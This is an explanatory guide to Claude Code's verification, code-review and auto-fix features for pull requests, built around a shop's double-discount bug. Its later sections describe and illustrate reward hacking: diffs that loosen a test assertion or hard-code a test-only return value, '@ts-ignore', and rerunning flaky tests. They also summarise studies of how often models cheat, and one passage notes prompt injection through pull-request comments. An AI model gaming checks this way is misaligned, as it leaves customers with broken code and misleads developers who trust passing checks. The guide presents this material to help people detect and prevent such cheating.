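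Since agents repair bugs much more reliably than they find them, the easiest improvement is to tell Claude what correct behavior looks like. In *WebTestBench* (2026), another benchmark for testing agents, the agent first turns the user's request into a checklist of behaviors, then tries each one in the browser and marks it as a pass or a fail. If the checklist leaves out a behavior, the agent won't test it.

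The shop's developer can supply the list along with the request:

- SPRING10 reduces a €40 basket to €36.
- Clicking "Apply" again, or reloading the page and applying the code again, leaves the total at €36.
- An expired code leaves the total at €40 and shows a message.

Given the second line, Claude no longer has to guess that a customer might click twice. A developer who keeps giving the same instructions can save them as a skill, a text file that Claude loads when it is relevant. Claude Code also has a built-in `/verify` skill that builds the app, runs it and observes the change.

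These checks don't carry over to the next change unless Claude also saves them as tests. Anthropic's own programmers depend heavily on such tests because Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the Claude Code team's code, according to *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026). Osmani writes that without automatic verification, a person can supervise only one or two Claude agents at a time.

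Osmani would start with end-to-end tests, which follow a whole task in the running app, such as a purchase, from basket to confirmation page. When one fails, it can show the failed step and a screenshot, whereas a narrower test might report only a timeout. Osmani considers these tests hard to fool because "either the whole feature works or it doesn't", but a test that clicks "Apply" once would pass despite the discount bug.

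Osmani's next recommendation, property tests, fits this bug much better. The developer states a rule that must always hold, and a program generates thousands of inputs that might break it. One common rule is idempotency, which means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. If *f* applies the discount code to a basket, then *f*(*f*(basket)) must equal *f*(basket). The faulty server turns €40 into €36 and then €36 into €32.40, so almost any basket would expose the bug. Generated inputs also avoid a weakness of having Claude check its own work, which is that its checks can rely on the same assumptions as its code.

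Having a separate model do the checking may help for the same reason. Osmani cites an internal Anthropic test in which a separate grader with written criteria raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. That test was on generating structured files, though, and 10 points was the largest gain, not the average.

Osmani warns that if a test fails at random, the agent learns to run it again instead of fixing the code. Anthropic adds that an agent must not be able to weaken the test used to judge its work. It advises committing the test first, then blocking changes to the test files while Claude makes the repair. At the shop, the developer would commit the double-click test while it still fails and block changes to it, so that Claude could make it pass only by correcting the server.

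### When to turn auto-verify off

The clearest reason to turn auto-verify off is that an app can run only against live data. Until the shop has a test database, the developer should test the app by hand. Turning auto-verify off isn't a complete safeguard, because Claude keeps its preview tools and can still use them on request, so the developer should also tell Claude not to run the app.

Slow builds are another reason to turn the setting off. If the shop takes three minutes to rebuild, checking after each small edit takes more time than it saves. The developer can instead let Claude finish a group of edits and then ask for one thorough check before the commit, though a fault is harder to trace after ten edits than after one. Changes that can't affect the running app, such as corrections to its documentation, don't need the check.

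Setting `"autoVerify": false` turns off auto-verify. Because the setting is in a shared file, it also turns off the check for colleagues once it reaches the main branch.

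## Having Claude review the code before people see it

The discount field now runs, but a second click on "Apply" still takes off another 10%, which cuts the €40 basket to €32.40. Someone reading only the code will see the bug if they consider what a second request would do, but will probably miss it if they check only that 10% of €40 is €4.

Claude can review the code before the developer pushes the branch, and again once the pull request is open. Anthropic's tools for this have confusingly similar names.

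### "Review code", `/code-review` and Code Review

The "Review code" button from the February update has Claude review the session's current diff. The developer can answer Claude's comments or ask for a revision. Anthropic limits this review to compile errors, definite logic errors, security vulnerabilities and obvious bugs. Claude ignores style, formatting, faults that were there before the change, and anything a linter (a program that scans code for common mistakes) would report.

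Users can also start a review by typing `/code-review`. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the command covers uncommitted edits and commits not yet in the branch's upstream, which is usually its copy on GitHub. If a push leaves nothing to review, users can name a target, such as the pull request's number or the range `main...discount-code`.

The effort level controls how much Claude reports. At `low`, it lists only the findings it is most confident in, and the levels from `medium` to `max` search more broadly. If the user types no level, Claude Code reuses the last one they typed, even if that was in an earlier session. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) advises setting the level again when the risk changes. Otherwise, a developer who chose `low` for a spelling correction last week gets the same light review for code that handles money.

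With `--comment`, the command also posts its findings on the pull request, and with `--fix`, Claude edits the files to address them. Osmani recommends committing first, because Claude Code's undo command, `/rewind`, may not reverse edits from a review that ran in the background. `/code-review ultra` runs a deeper review in Anthropic's cloud, and Anthropic may bill for this review separately.

Code Review is a managed service that reviews pull requests on GitHub. An organization's owner turns it on for chosen repositories, and developers then don't have to start reviews themselves.

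| | "Review code" button | `/code-review` | Code Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Claude reads | The session's current diff | New commits and uncommitted edits, or a target the user names | The pull request's diff and the code around it |
| Where findings appear | In the app's diff view | In a list in the desktop app, as text in the terminal, or on the pull request | On the pull request, with a summary and a check |
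| What it leaves out | Style, formatting, older faults, anything a linter catches | At `low`, findings Claude is less sure of | By default, formatting preferences and missing tests |
| Can it block a merge? | No | No | Only if the team builds its own check on the results |

Anthropic launched the managed service as a research preview on 9 March 2026. Its manual still called it a preview in late October, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), published on 23 November, describes it as generally available. A Taiwanese news report, *Anthropic Claude Code 程式碼審查全面開放 效率提升三倍* (林, 2026), dates the full release to 15 October and says it is limited to the Team and Enterprise plans. Most reviews now take 6 to 10 minutes, according to that report, compared with an average of 20 during the preview. Customers can choose Quick, Standard or Deep reviews for each repository.

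Organizations with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic deletes their data immediately, couldn't use the preview. Developers on individual plans can't use the service either, but they can still use `/code-review`.

### From a pull request to a ranked list

When the shop's developer opens the discount pull request, several Claude agents start reading it in parallel on Anthropic's computers. Each looks for a different kind of problem, such as logic errors, security holes or broken edge cases. They also read code outside the diff, because a change can be correct in itself and still break code that depends on it.

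Reading the code around a change can reveal bugs that nobody was looking for. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a review of a pull request to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system. Claude found an existing type mismatch in nearby code that silently wiped a cache of encryption keys at every sync.

Suppose the agents report five possible problems in the shop's code. Two are the double discount, described in different words. The third is a claim that the server accepts expired codes. The fourth is an old rounding error in the delivery price, and the fifth is a variable name that breaks the project's written conventions.

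A verification step then tests each candidate against what the code does. For the expired codes, it finds that another function checks the date before the discount rule runs, so it drops the claim. The service merges the two reports of the double discount, sorts the rest by severity and posts them. The shop's summary might read:

| Severity | Place | Issue |
|---|---|---|
| Important | `api/discount.js:42` | Applying SPRING10 twice takes 10% off the reduced total, so a €40 basket costs €32.40 |
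| Nit | `web/checkout.js:18` | The name `dc` breaks the naming rule in `CLAUDE.md` |
| Pre-existing | `api/delivery.js:77` | The delivery price drops the cents before adding tax |

The August edition of Anthropic's *Code Review* defines an Important finding as a bug to fix before merging and a Nit as a minor issue that needn't delay the merge. `CLAUDE.md` is a file of project instructions that Claude reads in every session. By default, the reviewer treats new violations of those instructions as Nits.

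Each finding appears as a comment on the relevant line of code, with an expandable explanation of how Claude verified it. Claude doesn't answer replies to the comment or treat them as a dismissal, so a developer who disagrees with the finding has to resolve the comment's thread. If the developer agrees, they fix the code and push it.

The service also adds a check called "Claude Code Review" beside the shop's other checks. It always ends as neutral, GitHub's result for a check that neither passed nor failed, so it can't block a merge through branch protection. Unless another rule blocks the merge, the shop can merge the discount code with an Important finding still open.

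A team that wants a stricter rule can write a CI job that reads the check's machine-readable counts of findings and fails if any are Important. The job also has to handle missing results, because a review that crashes or times out ends as neutral too.

### What `REVIEW.md` changes

A team can change what the reviewer looks for with `REVIEW.md`, a text file of plain instructions in the repository's main folder. The agents that search for bugs and verify them receive it along with Anthropic's default guidance, and the agents that rank the findings consult it as well. The shop's file could look like this:

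```markdown
# Review instructions

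## Severity
Anything that changes what a customer pays is Important.
Naming is a Nit at most. Post at most three Nits and count the rest.

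## Skip
Lock files, and anything CI already checks.

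## Always check
- Applying a discount code twice gives the same total as applying it once.
- Every new price rule has a test for an expired code.
```

For the discount pull request, the file would change the review in these ways:

| Problem | Without the file | With the file |
|---|---|---|
| A code works twice | Claude has to think of the second click | The agents look for it in every review |
| No test tries an expired code | Claude doesn't report it, since missing tests are outside the default scope | Claude reports it as a gap |
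| Seven names break the conventions | Up to seven comments | Three comments and a count |
| The old rounding error in the delivery price | Pre-existing | Claude may raise it to Important |

The last row might annoy the developer, who gets an Important finding about code they didn't write. A more careful rule would be "anything this change does to what a customer pays". Anthropic also warns that long files weaken the most important rules.

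Useful instructions can also come from other documents. In *AI in the PR review loop*, a lesson from Anthropic's online courses, Claude reviews an insurance app in which a panel fetches data each time it redraws. The code works, but the project's plan requires the panel to store the data because the server allows only 50 requests a second. Claude reports the problem because one of its passes reads the plan, while a reviewer with only the diff would have no reason to object.

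Other teams mainly want to read less. In *Calming Down Claude's Code Reviews*, the developer mergesort (2026) calls Claude's average output "long, verbose" and uses `REVIEW.md` to cut it down. The post's sample review is a parody, and its format suggests Claude's GitHub Action, a cheaper tool that runs in a team's own CI, so the sample is weak evidence about the managed service. The complaint still matters in practice, because developers who learn to skim the comments will also skim the one about the double discount.

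Until recently, `REVIEW.md` had no effect on the local command, according to the manual's October edition and Osmani's guide of 24 November. Start Debugging's *Claude Code 2.1.333* (2026) reports that since the version released on 30 November, `/code-review` reads the file from the repository's default branch. If so, a developer who edits `REVIEW.md` on the discount branch won't see any difference until the edit reaches main, and nobody can loosen the local review of a change by editing the file in that same change. An AI agent writes Start Debugging's articles, so the behavior is worth confirming with a test rule.

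### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic published three sets of figures when it launched the service in March, all from its own pull requests. News coverage of the October release repeated the same figures, so they probably describe the March version.

Before Anthropic used Code Review, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, and afterwards 54% did. These figures don't measure how many bugs were found or fixed. Anthropic doesn't define "substantive" or say whether Claude's own comments count. If they do, a tool that comments on many pull requests would raise the share almost by definition. The 16% supports Anthropic's complaint that people were skimming, though some of the other 84% presumably needed no comment.

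Claude found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. It found issues in 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, with an average of 0.5. The 0.5 must include small pull requests without any issues, so those with issues averaged about 1.6.

Claude found more issues per line in small changes than in large ones. It averaged half an issue in changes of fewer than 50 lines, which is more than 10 per 1,000 lines, and 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines, which is fewer than 7.5 per 1,000. The published averages fit two explanations. Small changes may contain more bugs per line, because many of them are patches to delicate code, or Claude may find a smaller share of the bugs in a long diff, which would be a reason to keep pull requests short.

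The most impressive figure, that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, is evidence that Claude raises few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many bugs Claude misses. Suppose a month of changes contains 100 bugs. If everything Claude reports is a real bug, engineers have nothing to mark as incorrect, so the rate is 0% whether Claude reports 30 of the bugs or 95.

The verification step makes this worse because it can remove findings but not add them. A stricter filter reduces false alarms but may also discard real bugs that Claude couldn't confirm.

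Even as a measure of false alarms, the figure depends on how many findings engineers rate. Each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and an engineer can ignore both. If engineers rated only 40 of 1,000 findings and marked 8 as wrong, those 8 would be 0.8% of all findings but 20% of the rated ones. Anthropic hasn't said how many findings its engineers rated.

Measuring what the reviewer misses requires testing it on changes with known bugs. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Code team does this by turning every past incident into a test case, and it drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise the score. The March announcement doesn't include such a score. In November, Anthropic cautioned that Claude Ship, the set of agents that now includes Code Review, may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

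### One review or one per push

Anthropic says a review costs $15 to $25 on average, and it bills this on top of the subscription. The charge depends on how much text the models read and write, so a review costs more when the pull request is large or there are many possible issues to verify.

How often the reviews run matters at least as much. Each repository can be set to run a review when the pull request opens, after every push, or only on request. Suppose the discount pull request opens and the developer then pushes four times, to repair the old test, fix the double discount, add a test for expired codes and reword a message.

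| Setting | Reviews | Cost of this pull request | Cost of 40 like it in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, when it opens | 1 | $15–25 | $600–1,000 |
| After every push | 5 | $75–125 | $3,000–5,000 |
| On request, just before the colleague reads it | 1 | $15–25 | $600–1,000 |

Reviewing a change as small as the discount field should cost less than the average review. One setting would still cost about five times as much as the other if the five reviews cost about the same.

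A single review at the start is cheap but doesn't cover the four later pushes, one of which contains the fix for the bug it found. A review on request costs the same and covers the finished code, but the developer has to remember to ask for it by commenting `@claude review` on the pull request. For a small team, I would combine a review on request with running `/code-review` before the first push, since the local command catches some of the bugs before the paid review.

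The $15 to $25 range may be out of date. Anthropic first gave it in March, and the October manual repeats it along with the old 20-minute average. The range isn't broken down into separate prices for Quick, Standard and Deep reviews. An owner can see the actual average cost for each repository in the service's settings, so a week's trial on one repository would be a better guide.

Owners can also set a monthly limit. Once the organization reaches it, the service skips further reviews and leaves a comment on the pull request explaining why. Unreviewed changes can still be merged, so with a tight limit, changes made late in the month get the least review.

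### Cloudflare's reviewer

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare built its own code review system and published much more data about it. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) covers 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (the term for pull requests on GitLab, Cloudflare's code host) between 10 March and 9 April 2026.

Cloudflare's design resembles Anthropic's. Up to seven agents examine the change for different kinds of problem, including security, performance and documentation. A coordinator then merges duplicates, drops weak findings and decides how serious the rest are. Cloudflare benefited most from telling each agent what to ignore. For example, its security agent is told not to report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions.

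Cloudflare's average review cost $1.19, and half of its reviews finished within 3 minutes 39 seconds. Anthropic's service costs $15 to $25 per review, about 13 to 21 times as much. Cloudflare's figure covers only the models, though, not the engineers who built and maintain the system. One of those models cost Cloudflare nothing because it runs on the company's own platform.

Much of the saving comes from reviewing small changes less thoroughly. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets two agents and costs 20 cents on average, while a full review costs $1.68. Any change to files that look security-related gets the full review, however short. The shop could do something similar by hand, reserving Deep reviews for the repository with the payment code.

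Cloudflare's merge requests averaged 2.7 reviews each, for a total cost of about $3.25 per merge request. An average of 2.7 reviews is a more realistic guide for the shop than the five I made up. At Anthropic's prices, 2.7 reviews would cost roughly $40 to $68.

Unlike Code Review, Cloudflare's system can approve a change or block it. A single warning still leads to approval, but any critical finding blocks the merge. A person can override the system by commenting "break glass", and engineers did so on 288 merge requests, or 0.6% of the total. Cloudflare is proud of this figure, but it doesn't show how often a block was wrong, because the total includes the many merge requests that the system never blocked. Some overrides may also have been for urgent fixes rather than false alarms.

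The agents produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. In Cloudflare's table, the code quality agent rated 6,460 of its 74,898 findings as critical, or 8.6%. This contradicts Cloudflare's statement that its security agent had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%.

Cloudflare lists the kinds of bugs that reviewers like its own regularly struggle with, though it doesn't estimate how many its system misses. These reviewers lack information about why a system is designed the way it is, and they can't confirm that every program depending on a changed interface has been updated to match. They also miss bugs that depend on timing. The shop could have one of these even after a repair. If the server checks whether the basket already has a discount before applying one, two requests that arrive at almost the same moment could both pass the check before either saves its result.

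### Claude reviewing Claude

At the shop, Claude wrote the discount rule, tested it in the browser and then reviewed it. If it missed the possibility of a second click when writing the rule, it may miss it again when reviewing. This is the main objection to the arrangement, and paddo raises it against Anthropic's own process. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) describes several layers of automated review, and by paddo's reading every reviewer in them is a Claude model.

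paddo has a second company's model review the same code after Claude: OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok or Google's Gemini. In logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026, paddo found 51 of these second reviews on changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it against the code, and in 29 it found a serious one. One was a refund that the system counted twice after a timeout at the payment company, a close relative of the shop's double discount. Codex and Grok each found it independently.

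The 29 out of 51 can't be taken as a 57% failure rate, because the 51 are reviews rather than separate changes, and the serious bugs came from only about ten changes. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29. Developers had added commits between some of the paired reviews, so a few of the bugs didn't exist yet when Claude reviewed the code. paddo calls the numbers rough, ran Claude only at medium effort, and had a small model extract the counts.

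A more basic problem is that paddo had no comparison. Almost any second review finds something the first one missed, so to show that a *different* model matters, paddo would have had to run Claude a second time on the same code and count what it found.

paddo's other tests come closer to the point. They replay real changes from a working codebase and grade each model's code with the tests from the original fix. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction at four different effort levels, and Claude Sonnet never did so in 80 runs. These tests concern writing code, not reviewing it, and paddo presumably picked the clearest cases. They do show that a model can repeat its own mistake with great consistency. Changing the model didn't always help either, since no model from any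 company passed on one of the changes.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the reviewers' errors are correlated, meaning how much more likely the second reviewer is to miss a bug if the first one missed it. Suppose a year's changes contain 100 bugs and each reviewer misses 40. If their errors are unrelated, the second reviewer misses 40% of the 40 bugs the first one missed, which leaves 16.

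Suppose Claude never recognizes 30 of the 100 bugs and misses 10 of the other 70 by chance. A second Claude review still misses the 30 but catches most of the 10.

| Reviews | Bugs left if errors are unrelated | Bugs left if Claude never sees 30 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 16 | 31 |
| 5 | 1 | 30 |

If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of the bugs, the share that both miss is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With *p* = 0.4, the second column has ρ = 0 and the third has ρ of about 0.64. A model from another company that missed just as many bugs alone, but whose errors had a correlation of only 0.2 with Claude's, would leave 21 bugs after two reviews, which is much better than a second Claude review would do.

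All these values are invented. To measure the real correlation for code review, someone would have to compare repeated reviews by one model with reviews by different models, using the same frozen changes with known bugs. Cloudflare's data can't be used for this because its system uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot mostly to divide up the work. One agent is mainly responsible for catching a bug in the price calculation, and the coordinator works from the agents' reports, so it is unlikely to find a bug that none of them noticed.

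The objection is stronger for some bugs than for others. Claude may miss a bug because it didn't look in the right place. More agents should help with that, especially if each has a different task, as in Code Review. But Claude may also see the faulty behavior and consider it correct. In the browser tests by Yao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 saw the empty sidebar and decided that the app was meant to work that way. Asking Claude again is less likely to correct that kind of mistake, and a verification step that uses Claude might even discard the right answer.

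For the second kind, the reviewer needs information that it can't get from the code. The line in `REVIEW.md` about applying a code twice provides it, so Claude only has to check a stated rule. A test for the double click does the same job, and its result doesn't depend on which model wrote the code. Neither helps with a rule that nobody at the shop has thought to write down. For those rules, a model from another company is a cheap addition when a change affects payments, provided somebody checks its findings, since about a quarter of those from paddo's second models were wrong.

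## Having Claude repair a pull request after it is opened

The shop's developer has corrected the double discount, pushed the branch and opened the pull request. GitHub runs the shop's three checks, and two fail. Between February and November 2026, Anthropic added several ways for Claude to make such repairs. They differ mainly in where they run, which determines whether the work continues after the developer shuts the laptop.

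### Auto-fix in the desktop app

Once a pull request is open, the session shows a CI status bar with a switch for auto-fix. With the switch on, a repair goes like this:

1. The app keeps asking GitHub for the check results, using the GitHub CLI (`gh`).
2. If a check has failed, Claude reads its output, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Claude edits the code on the branch.
4. It commits the repair and pushes it.
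5. GitHub runs the checks again, and the app waits for the new results.

The developer needs `gh` installed and signed in. If it is missing, the app prompts the developer to install it the first time they try to create a pull request. The app also sends a desktop notification when CI finishes, which is useful even with auto-fix off.

In a local session, all of this happens on the developer's machine, so repairs will probably stop when the developer closes the app. The failed check stays on GitHub, and Claude can deal with it later. In Manual mode, a repair will probably stop at the first permission prompt if the developer is away.

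### Auto-fix in the cloud

In March 2026 Anthropic brought auto-fix to cloud sessions, which continue after the developer closes the app. GitHub notifies Claude when a check fails or a reviewer comments, so Claude doesn't have to keep checking. The notifications work only if Claude's GitHub App is installed on the repository, even when a cloud session can already open the repository.

Running `/autofix-pr` in the terminal finds the current branch's pull request, starts a cloud session and turns on auto-fix. The developer can also paste a pull request's address into a session, or ask Claude to watch one from the phone app. The setting covers one pull request at a time. The developer can turn the setting off or tell Claude to stop watching.

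Claude pushes a repair only if it is confident in the fix and the fix doesn't conflict with earlier instructions. If a comment has several possible meanings, or acting on it would change the program's design, Claude asks the developer first. It notes duplicates in the session and moves on.

Cloud auto-fix can't respond to merge conflicts by itself, because GitHub sends no notification when a change to main creates one. Suppose a colleague merges the new delivery form, which changes the same lines of the checkout page as the discount pull request. The discount pull request then can't be merged until the developer asks Claude to rebase the branch, which means reapplying its commits on top of the current main.

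Claude may also answer reviewers on GitHub. Its replies appear under the developer's username, labeled as coming from Claude Code. Some teams have automation that deploys a program or changes servers when someone posts a particular comment. This automation may ignore the label, so a reply from Claude can set it off. Anthropic suggests leaving auto-fix off in repositories with such automation.

The cloud version is a research preview for Pro, Max and Team users and for Enterprise users with certain seats. Anthropic doesn't charge separately for the cloud computer, but the work counts toward the same usage limits as the account's other Claude use. Network access is limited by default, so a test that contacts the payment provider could fail in Claude's session for reasons unrelated to the code.

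### PR Steward, `/ship` and `/steward`

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of three agents for pull requests. Code Review finds problems, PR Steward repairs them, and Claude Approvals applies a team's rules about who has to approve what. The last two are in beta.

PR Steward runs in the cloud and works on failed checks, merge conflicts and feedback from Code Review, other review tools and colleagues. After every push, it posts a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it. Developers can redirect it by commenting `@claude` with an instruction, or stop it with `@claude stop`.

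An admin turns on PR Steward for each repository. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Ship*, recommends starting in Manual mode, in which PR Steward does nothing until a developer comments `@claude steward`. This mode is unrelated to the permission mode of the same name.

PR Steward neither approves nor merges pull requests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*. Anthropic writes more cautiously that it designed PR Steward that way, and advises teams to require approvals through branch protection, which holds even if an agent misbehaves. If the developer has already switched on auto-merge, a repair by PR Steward can still lead to a merge, because it may make the last required check pass.

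Developers who don't want to wait for an admin can type `/ship` in their own session. According to Osmani, the command then does the following:

1. It commits all pending changes, creating a branch if necessary.
2. It pushes them and opens a pull request in the developer's name.
3. It runs `/code-review`, unless Code Review has already examined the commit, and fixes the findings it judges to be valid.
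4. It watches the pull request for up to seven days and works on failed checks, conflicts and comments. The watch ends early if someone merges or closes the pull request.

The first step can include files the developer didn't mean to share, because `/ship` includes every new file that Git doesn't ignore. If the developer had exported customer orders to `orders.csv` while testing, that file would go to GitHub too. Osmani advises first running `git status`, which lists the pending changes. Claude also announces the commit, and the developer can press Esc to cancel it.

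`/ship` does not commit changes to files whose names suggest they contain secrets, or to files that set rules, including `CLAUDE.md`, `REVIEW.md` and everything in the `.claude` and `.github` folders, so the developer has to commit the shop's `.claude/launch.json` by hand. In a public repository, `/ship` does not commit any pending changes.

By default, `/ship` reads comments from the developer, from people with write access to the repository and from Claude's GitHub App. In a public project, this excludes comments from strangers, who could use them for prompt injection. `/ship +my-lint-bot` also includes comments from that bot, and Claude checks the bot's claims against the code before acting on them. `/ship 41` has Claude watch pull request 41, and `/ship stop` ends the watch.

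`/steward` looks after an open pull request from the developer's own session, whereas the comment `@claude steward` calls the cloud agent. A watch can last up to seven days, but in a local session it presumably needs the computer to stay on, so few laptops will reach that limit.

| | Desktop auto-fix | Cloud auto-fix | `/ship` | PR Steward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The developer's session | Anthropic's cloud | The developer's session | Anthropic's cloud by default |
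| What it responds to | Failed checks and, in the current version, some comments | Failed checks and comments | Failed checks, conflicts and comments | Failed checks, conflicts and comments |
| How to stop it | The switch | The switch, or a message to Claude | `/ship stop` | `@claude stop` |
| Who can turn it on | The developer | The developer, once the GitHub App is installed | The developer | An admin, on the Team and Enterprise plans |

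It is better to use only one of these per pull request, because two agents responding to the same failure could push competing repairs. After a cloud agent has pushed, the developer needs to download its commits before editing the branch again.

### What the repairs cost

The commands the developer runs use Claude Code in the ordinary way, so its general cost is a rough guide to theirs. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gives an average for companies of about $13 per developer per active day, and says the cost stays below $30 a day for 90% of users. Those figures cover everything a developer does with Claude Code, including writing the code. A single managed review costs $15 to $25, which is more than the average for a full day.

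PR Steward can also increase the cost of reviews if Code Review runs after every push, because each push by PR Steward triggers another review. Admins can set monthly spending limits for both agents. Eligible Enterprise customers can claim at least $10,000 in credits until 15 January 2027, but must spend them within 30 days of claiming them.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar mode called "Watch and fix". Codex also reviews code when a developer comments `@codex review` or `@codex security review` on a pull request, and teams can make the reviews automatic, according to OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*. Since August 2026, Plus and Pro users can also set up a ChatGPT task that starts when a pull request changes, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. If an action needs approval, ChatGPT pauses until the user has reviewed it. These tasks are general-purpose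 and can also respond to emails and Slack messages, so the user has to write the instructions for any repair.

### Two red checks on the discount pull request

The shop's build check includes a type checker, a program that looks for values of the wrong kind. It fails with this message about the checkout page:

```text
'reply.discountAmount' is possibly 'undefined'.
```

The server includes `discountAmount` in its reply only if the discount code is valid. If a customer enters an expired code, the page tries to format a missing number and breaks. Claude tried only SPRING10 in the browser, and the dev server doesn't run the type checker, so the error first appeared in CI.

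The right repair makes the page handle the missing number by leaving the total at €40 and showing the customer a message that the code has expired. It should include a test for an expired code.

The wrong repair adds a single line, `// @ts-ignore`, above the faulty one. This makes the type checker ignore errors on the faulty line, so the check passes but the page still breaks. A partly correct repair treats a missing discount as zero. The total is then correct and the type check passes, but the customer gets no message and clicks "Apply" again. Only someone who knows what the owner asked for would object to this repair.

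The test check fails for a different reason. One test places an order, waits half a second and looks for the confirmation email. On a busy CI machine the email sometimes takes longer. Programmers call such a test flaky, because it can pass or fail on the same code.

Claude should first look for evidence that the failure is unrelated to discounts. In this case, the diff doesn't touch the email code, and the same test failed on main last week. Claude can then rerun the failed job once with `gh run rerun --failed`, without editing anything, and tell the developer what it found. The lasting repair is to make the test wait until the email arrives, preferably in a separate pull request so that the discount diff stays short.

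Claude might respond wrongly by rewriting email code that works, deleting the test, or rerunning the job until it passes. Rerunning often produces a pass even when the bug is real. Suppose a test sends two discount requests at the same moment and fails in one run out of five because the server sometimes accepts both. The chance of three failures in three runs is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so an agent that accepts the first pass in three runs would get one 99.2% of the time. An intermittent failure in code that the pull request changes therefore needs an explanation before anyone calls it flaky.

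### Ambiguous comments and repairs that keep failing

Review comments are harder to act on than compiler errors because they can be ambiguous. If a colleague writes "Rename `dc` to `discountCode`", Claude can make the change and push it. But a colleague who writes "Shouldn't discounts stack?" may be asking whether customers can combine two different codes, or whether the double discount they noticed is intentional. If Claude takes the question as a request, it could put back the bug that charges €32.40.

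Cloud auto-fix is supposed to ask the developer in such a case, and the developer should probably ask the colleague. Reviewers can help by writing comments that state the desired result, such as "a second code should replace the first". They also need to know that an agent is reading their comments, since it may commit a change in response to a remark meant to start a discussion.

A repair can also fail repeatedly. Each push starts the whole set of checks, so if CI takes 12 minutes, five attempts take an hour. Later attempts are often worse than the first because Claude is then patching its own earlier changes. A developer can tell Claude at the start to stop after two failed repairs and report what it tried. They can also review the combined diff of all the attempts, since code from an abandoned idea can remain after the check passes.

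If Claude pushes a repair after the colleague has approved the pull request, the colleague won't have seen the final code. GitHub can cancel earlier approvals when new commits arrive, but an administrator has to turn that on.

### Passing a test without fixing the code

Suppose the developer's correction stops the second click but doesn't cover a customer who reloads the page and enters SPRING10 again. The colleague adds a test for this, which expects €36. The server returns €32.40, the check fails and auto-fix begins. Claude could turn the check green by weakening the test:

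```diff
-  expect(total).toBe(36);
+  expect(total).toBeLessThan(40);
```

Or it could leave the test alone and make the server recognize it:

```diff
+  // special case for the reload test
+  if (basket.id === "test-reload") return 36;
```

Customers who reload the page still pay €32.40 in both cases. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent gets the result that counts as success without doing the job. It is the most serious weakness of automatic repair, because the developer turned on auto-fix to avoid looking at the pull request and has no reason to look once the checks pass.

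Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside the first version of Claude Code in February 2025. Its system card for the model reported that, in tools like Claude Code, Claude occasionally hard-coded the values that tests expected or changed the tests to match its output. It usually did this after several attempts at a proper solution had failed, and it often left a comment noting the special case. Auto-fix creates the same conditions, because each failed repair leads to another attempt.

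The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported that hard-coding of this kind, averaged over several tests, fell by 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4 compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A simple instruction against it also worked much better on the new models than on the old one. The percentages are relative, so a developer can't tell from them how often the new models hard-code. A 67% fall would leave a rate of about 20% if the old rate was 60%, and about 2% if it was 6%.

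METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that cheating rates vary widely by task. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one large set of tasks, but in 30.4% on another. METR suggested one possible reason, which is that the model could see exactly how its work would be scored in the second set. A pull request is closer to the second set, because the tests are in the repository and Claude can read them.

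*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) has the cleanest design because it takes programming tasks from existing benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written description. A solution that follows the description must then fail, so every pass is a cheat and nobody has to judge the model's intentions. On one version built from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks. The models edited tests and wrote special cases, and also used subtler tricks, such as changing what "equal" means for an object or counting the calls to a function so it could return a different answer each time.

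That 76% is far too high an estimate for ordinary repairs, because most failed checks have an honest solution. But a test does sometimes contradict a request, as the shop's old test did by expecting only the total. Changing that test was the correct repair, and an instruction to make the checks pass doesn't help Claude recognize such a case.

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. It records how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

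| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude is among the better models here, but a 4.1% cheating rate isn't negligible for repairs that run unattended. If that rate applied to each repair independently, a team with 40 repairs a month would have about an 81% chance of at least one cheat in a given month. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, the chance would be 27%.

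The average could come from a very uneven pattern, though. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and almost never in the other 24 would also score about 4%, and the risk at the shop would then depend almost entirely on whether the shop's failed checks resembled that scenario. The tracker's cheating rate is also not specific to tests in CI, so it is better evidence for ranking these models than for estimating how often auto-fix will weaken a test.

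### Signs in the diff

A reviewer of an automatic repair should look first for changes to files the repair had no reason to touch. Most of the signs below also have innocent explanations, so they are reasons to ask questions.
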